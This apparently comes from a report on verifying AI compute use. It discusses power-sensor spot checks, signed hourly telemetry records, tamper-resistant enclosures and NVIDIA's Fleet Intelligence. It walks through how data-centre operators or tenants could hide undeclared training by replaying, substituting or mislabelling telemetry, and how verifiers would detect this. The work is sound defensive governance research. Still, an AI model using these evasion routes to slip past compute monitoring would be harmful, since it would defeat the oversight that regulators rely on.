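Suppose a GPU was active for 720 hours in a month and its declared jobs needed 8.64 × 10^20 operations. At 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization, those jobs would take 600 hours. The GPU could have spent the other 120 hours on hidden work, but an honest operator whose software achieved only 33% utilization would also have needed the full 720. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed utilization, possibly with compensation, so that fewer honest operators trigger an alarm.

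### Unpredictable spot checks

A verifier can examine independent measurements for just a sample of GPUs and times. Suppose an operator substitutes traces in a fraction *f* of all intervals, where an interval is one hour on one GPU. The verifier picks *k* intervals at random and compares the operator's telemetry with the independent measurements for those intervals.

The formula for rerunning a sample of training blocks also applies here. If a check always exposes a substitution, each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding nothing, so the chance of catching the operator at least once is:

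1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the operator substitutes 5% of its traces, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting it. The chance is about the same whether there are 10,000 intervals or 10 million, so spot checks take much less work than full monitoring.

The number of checks needed depends on how much of the fleet's time the hidden work takes. At a company with 25,000 H100s, a 10^26-operation run would use about a third of a year's GPU-hours, and eight checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. At a company with a million H100s, the same run would use only 0.8% of the GPU-hours, and the verifier would need about 375 checks for the same chance.

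Real checks will miss some substitutions. If each check exposes a substituted trace with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. With *f* at 5% and *d* at 50%, 60 checks would catch the operator 78% of the time, and it would take 119 to get back to 95%. False alarms also accumulate. If a check wrongly flags an honest interval 1% of the time, an honest operator has a 45% chance of at least one alarm in 60 checks. The verifier should therefore follow up an alarm with more checks before accusing the operator.

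The formula fails if the operator can predict the checks, since it could send honest telemetry whenever one was due. To prevent this, the probe could record continuously, and the operator would commit to its telemetry with a hash before the verifier revealed which intervals it wanted to compare. Otherwise, the operator could prepare telemetry for those intervals to match the probe's recording.

The operator must also be unable to predict which GPUs the verifier will check. If it kept all its hidden training on the same 5% of GPUs, no number of checks on the others would detect it. A verifier with too few probes to cover them all could have inspectors fit an identical sealed box to every GPU and put working probes in only some of the boxes, so that the operator would not know which GPUs were being monitored.

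To compare two recordings, the verifier also has to line them up in time. Richart and colleagues' power meters could not reach a time server, so they corrected the clocks afterwards by matching small variations in the mains frequency, which are the same on every power rail. Two of the four meters were about two seconds behind, an error that would matter a lot in a five-second recording. A verifier could use this method to align its own meters without relying on the operator's clock.

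### Keeping the sensor honest

The main objection to relying on the verifier's own sensors is that an operator with physical access can interfere with them as well as with software. The operator might bypass a sensor, move it to another GPU or feed it a false signal. The sensor could then produce a substituted trace, which the verifier might trust more than ordinary telemetry because it came from the verifier's own instrument.

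The verifier has to know that all the power goes through the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting data centres for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also compare the metered power with the capacity of the cooling and electrical equipment and with the heat the building gives off. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so a large unmetered supply would be hard to conceal from someone measuring the cooling system.

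To rule out the possibility that someone moved a sensor, inspectors would trace the cable from the probe to the GPU during installation, record the GPU's identity, and seal the probe and GPU in one enclosure. They could later check the seals on a random sample of sensors. The spot-check formula also applies to these inspections if the inspectors can recognize a damaged seal. Cameras could cover the time between visits. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access, as well as verifiable control over who enters.

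A false signal could enter before or after the sensor. The enclosure has to cover enough of the power cable that only the GPU's own current affects the probe. To protect the probe's output, the sensor should sign each reading, along with a sequence number and a time-beacon value, inside the enclosure with a key that the operator can't reach.

Today's GPUs lack this protected read path, which would be easier to build outside the GPU. Baker and colleagues point out that separate sensors can work with existing chips and can be designed to put security before performance. A simple device with a published design is also much easier for both sides to inspect than a GPU.

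Several proposals treat seals and signing keys as an insufficient defence against tampering unless people also guard the equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes physical security a prerequisite, including controlled access and inspectors who check that devices are wired correctly. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that someone must monitor and inspect the protective enclosures.

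The operator, too, has reasons to distrust the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, so a probe that detects training might also help a rival steal the model. Baker and colleagues propose letting the operator take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. Inspectors would read the recordings on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. A lower sensor sampling rate would probably also reduce the risk of theft, with little loss of accuracy.

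### What the sensors would cost

The parts are cheap. Rahman's budget for a follow-up project, published on the funding site Manifund, lists a Rogowski coil at $150, a multi-channel converter that digitizes the signals at $200, and a small computer at $120. If one converter and one computer served eight GPUs, the parts would cost about $190 per GPU, or $1.9 million for 10,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour, $190 would rent a GPU for about four days. But these are laboratory parts, and the estimate leaves out sealed enclosures, secure keys and installation.

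Other instruments are also fairly cheap to develop. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. MIRI does not consider component prices an obstacle to the defences it describes.

Scale is a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could require a sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Measuring each chip's power precisely might also require changing the server's design. One sensor per rack would be much simpler but less accurate.

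Staff may be the largest continuing cost, because the regulator would probably have to monitor the probes on site. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times would take at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. The cost per GPU would be small at a site with 100,000 GPUs, but the expense would be hard to justify at a site with 500.

Developers also need to test how well the protections withstand a determined attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan for such tests. A government-funded institute would attack Lucid's system without showing the company its test plan beforehand, and would publish the results even if the system failed. The attacks would include false power telemetry and physical tampering. Lucid aims to estimate an H100's computation from its power use to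 within 10%, but an error of that size could still hide undeclared training runs at the largest companies.

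## A complete evidence record tested against both adversaries

Suppose GPU A had a protected read path and could sign an entry for every hour of its use. The table illustrates what such an entry might contain, using entry 42 from the earlier log, recorded while GPU A was answering users' questions at 400 watts. No current GPU produces a record like this.

| Field | Entry 42 |
|---|---|
| Device identity | GPU A's attestation key, with its certificates |
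| Verifier's nonce | The number sent at 02:00 |
| Start and end | 01:00–02:00 |
| Sequence number | 42 |
| Hash of previous entry | 3a |
| Energy counter | 500.40 kWh at the start, 500.80 kWh at the end |
| Running-time counter | 1,250 hours at the start, 1,251 hours at the end |
| Monitor version | Hash of the monitoring firmware |
| Readings | Hash of 3,600 sets of readings, one for each second |
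| Workload commitment | Hash of the declaration: inference with a named model |
| Signature | GPU A's, covering all the fields above |

The verifier sends every GPU a new nonce on the hour. Entry 41 contains the nonce from 01:00 and entry 42 the nonce from 02:00. If each entry arrives within a minute of its nonce, the 0.40 kilowatt-hour difference between their final energy totals must be energy used in that hour, give or take a minute.

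GPU A can't check the workload commitment before signing it, because the declaration comes from the host's software. The signature still fixes the declaration before the verifier chooses which hours to examine, so the operator can't change it afterwards.

### The order of checks

1. The verifier's registry lists GPU A. Is there an entry from it for this hour?
2. Does the signature match the key that the registry lists for GPU A, and are the certificates still valid?
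3. Is the monitoring firmware an approved version?
4. Does the entry contain the right nonce, and do its start and end times fit?
5. Do the sequence number, the previous hash and the counters continue from the last entry?
6. Do the detailed readings match their hash, and do they agree with the energy counter? An average of 400 watts for an hour should add 0.40 kilowatt-hours.
7. Does the evidence fit the declared workload? The verifier runs its classifier on the readings and reruns a random sample of jobs.

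The classifier comes near the end because its verdict is worthless until the verifier knows where and when the readings originated.

An hour that fails any of the first six checks is *unaccounted*. A bad signature doesn't prove a violation, because a faulty disk can also damage a file, and a rejected entry doesn't show what GPU A was doing. The verifier should log the failed check as an incident and investigate it separately. An hour is *contradicted* if genuine evidence conflicts with the declaration. It is *supported* if it passes all seven checks, though this doesn't prove that the declaration is true.

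### Six cases

Each case concerns the hour from 02:00 to 03:00, for which GPU A should produce entry 43.

| Case | Responsible party | First failed check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised workload | Tenant | 7, if the classifier detects it | Contradicted if detected, otherwise supported |
| Replayed trace | Operator | 4 | Unaccounted |
| Trace from another GPU | Operator | 2 | Unaccounted |
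| Collection switched off | Operator | 1 | Unaccounted |
| False label on real work | Operator | 7, if the verifier reruns the job | Contradicted if rerun, otherwise supported |
| Honest outage | Nobody | 1, until the entry arrives | Unaccounted, then supported |

The disguised workload passes every integrity check because the measurements are all true, so detecting it depends on the classifier. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the detection rate for unseen disguises was below 90% for 5 of the 20 families.

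The verifier also has to decide how many alarms amount to a contradiction. At the study's error rates, an hour of ordinary training, split into 120 windows of 30 seconds, would set off about 119 alarms, and an hour of permitted work would set off three or four. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a more sensitive setting than a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse its customers. The regulator could therefore record an hour as contradicted while the provider records the same hour as supported.

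In the replay, the operator submits entry 42 a second time. Its signature is genuine, but it contains the 02:00 nonce instead of the 03:00 one. If the operator sent the real entry 43 with an older file of detailed readings, the file would not match its hash and the hour would fail check 6.

An entry from GPU B for the same hour would contain the right nonce, since the verifier sends the same one to every GPU. It would fail the signature check because GPU B signed it with a different key. The verifier should still count the entry towards GPU B's record, but only once.

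If the operator switches off collection, the counters in the next entry still show that GPU A was on and drew an average of 640 watts. They don't show what it was doing, so the hour remains unaccounted for. If the operator had declared that GPU A was off for repair, the counters would contradict the declaration.

The operator's best option here is to put a false label on training that produces a different model, because the classifier finds nothing wrong. Detection then depends on whether the verifier's random sample includes the job.

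For the honest outage, suppose a network switch fails at 02:30 and the operator replaces it at 14:30. GPU A stores entries 43 to 54 and sends them once the switch is replaced. No new nonce could reach it during the outage, so these entries repeat the 02:00 nonce and would normally fail check 4. The verifier can make an exception if the hash chain is unbroken from entry 42 to entry 55, which contains the 15:00 nonce. An operator would gain little by faking an outage to use this exception, because GPU A would still sign true readings.

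All these results depend on the protected read path. Without it, each of the operator's four kinds of tampering could end as "supported".

### A fleet report

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 registered GPUs and a regulator checks their records covering 30 days, a total of 7.2 million GPU-hours. All six cases occur during those 30 days, and the sizes below are invented.

| What happened | Supported | Contradicted | Unaccounted |
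|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work with complete records | 7,128,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised workload that the classifier missed | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Replayed traces | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Traces from other GPUs | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Collection switched off | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| False label that a rerun exposed | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Honest outage | 11,400 | 0 | 600 |
| **Total GPU-hours** | **7,149,400** | **15,000** | **35,600** |

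The regulator would see the totals and the list of failed checks, but not the first column. It could truthfully report that the evidence supported 99.3% of GPU-hours, but readers given only that figure would not learn that 35,600 GPU-hours were unaccounted for, enough for about 5 × 10^22 operations at the speed assumed earlier. The published report should therefore give all three totals.

The supported total includes 10,000 hours of hidden training, which the regulator could not detect from the record. The regulator should therefore publish the classifier's detection rates for unfamiliar disguises beside that total. A tenant's successful disguise makes the supported total wrong, while missing or rejected operator records add to the unaccounted total.

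Finding the false label would take a lot of work because it covers only about 0.2% of the fleet's hours. The regulator would have to rerun work from about 1,440 randomly chosen GPU-hours for a 95% chance of including at least one falsely labeled hour. After finding one, it could examine the rest of the job and might find evidence contradicting the label for all 15,000 hours.

The accidental outage leaves 600 hours unaccounted for because 50 GPUs lost their stored entries. These hours count towards the same total as the replayed ones, since the regulator has no evidence about either. The incident list should still list the two separately, because a failed switch accounts for the missing entries, while the operator would have to explain why it had submitted old entries as new ones.

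### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects some of this information. It announced the service in December 2025 as optional software to help data-centre operators find overheating, failing parts and wasted capacity. In the announcement, the company also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants.

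On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its previously optional Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service is supposed to help them show US export-control officials which GPUs they have and where. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but has not said when the requirement will take effect or how audits will confirm a GPU's location. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA* reports that NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

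The customer installs an open-source program, the agent, on each host. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, readings pass from the GPU through the driver, NVML and another NVIDIA monitoring tool to the agent, which sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. An operator controls every step between the GPU and NVIDIA's cloud. The current documentation does not describe the GPU signing this telemetry. The agent identifies itself with a digital token, which is stored on the host according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. The token can show which enrolled customer sent a power reading, but not that the reading came from a sensor.

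The service uses signatures in two other places. The first is attestation. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, only Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential computing mode support it, so H100s send telemetry without attestation. By default the agent attests each GPU every 24 hours, and NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives five minutes as the shortest interval. The customer can turn attestation off.

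The second is the inventory report, which NVIDIA's service can sign. NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can confirm that the service produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, it can include each GPU's identifier, the machine's location, firmware versions and the result of the last integrity check. These details would help in an export-control audit, but the report doesn't include power readings or workloads. Signing the report also doesn't correct false information that the host supplied.

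An auditor's software should check the detailed attestation results as well as the overall status, and treat a conflict between the two as unaccounted. The sample response in NVIDIA's documentation gives a machine's integrity as "Verified", although the details show a failed attestation and a nonce that did not match. The sample uses placeholder values, so it doesn't show that the service makes this mistake.

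Some of the service's features would help a verifier find gaps. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a "last seen" time for each machine and a chart of the percentage online over the past ten days. Customers can have the service remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but removed machines still appear in inventory reports. The reports also keep the original enrolment date, so an enrolled machine can't easily disappear from the history, but a machine the operator never enrolled wouldn't appear there at all.

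Other choices suit maintenance better than policing. An earlier version of the agent failed to send a machine's initial details if NVML could not detect one of its GPUs. NVIDIA fixed this, and the agent now reports the GPUs it can detect. This helps engineers, but a verifier would need a registry to notice the missing GPU. Charts that receive data only when something goes wrong now display messages such as "No error detected" when they are empty. A verifier should treat an empty chart as inconclusive unless other evidence shows that monitoring was working.

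With its default settings, the service would also handle the honest outage poorly. Each export covers the last minute of metrics, and the agent retries a failed export up to three times. The host keeps metrics for 24 hours, so an operator could probably recover the missing data after a 12-hour failure, but the recovered data would have no GPU signature to show it was genuine.

The service is much better suited to catching a tenant. An honest cloud provider can trust the agent on its own hosts, and the agent collects the kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. By default, it collects them once a minute. The classifier needs them once a second, but the provider can change the setting to match.

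### What existing GPUs can support

Building the full record would take changes of very different difficulty.

| Part of the record | In Fleet Intelligence | Needed against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | GPU identifiers, plus attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | An independent registry of existing attestation keys |
| Nonce | In attestation only | New firmware that puts it in every entry |
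| Sequence number and previous hash | None documented | New firmware |
| Counters | Readings that pass through the driver | New firmware, and probably new hardware to prevent resets |
| Monitor version | The agent reports its own version | A monitor inside the GPU's firmware, or attestation of the host's software |
| Workload commitment | None documented | Attested software on the CPU, and reruns |
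| Signature | On attestation evidence and inventory reports | New firmware with a protected read path |

A regulator could introduce the registry, reporting deadlines and three-column fleet report without changing any GPUs. Ansari also rates cloud billing records, rough power monitoring and workload classification in cooperative data centres as deployable now.

As an interim measure, an operator could also keep a hash-linked hourly log on today's hosts and send the verifier the latest hash. The entries could still be false, but the verifier could compare entries for randomly chosen hours with readings from an outside power meter.

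Some existing GPUs already have a security processor and an attestation key, so new firmware might let them sign their own telemetry. Outsiders can't tell whether this would work because NVIDIA hasn't published enough about how readings get from the power sensor to that processor. Ansari considers adapting the H100's internal performance counters the cheapest way to meter computation, but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because software can reach the counters through the firmware's interfaces.

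Ansari describes two designs for new hardware that would offer stronger protection. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a usage allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but no single sealed boundary would surround them. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but all of its security depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

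Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative providers in the meantime, and reserving the sealed design for agreements that need more assurance.
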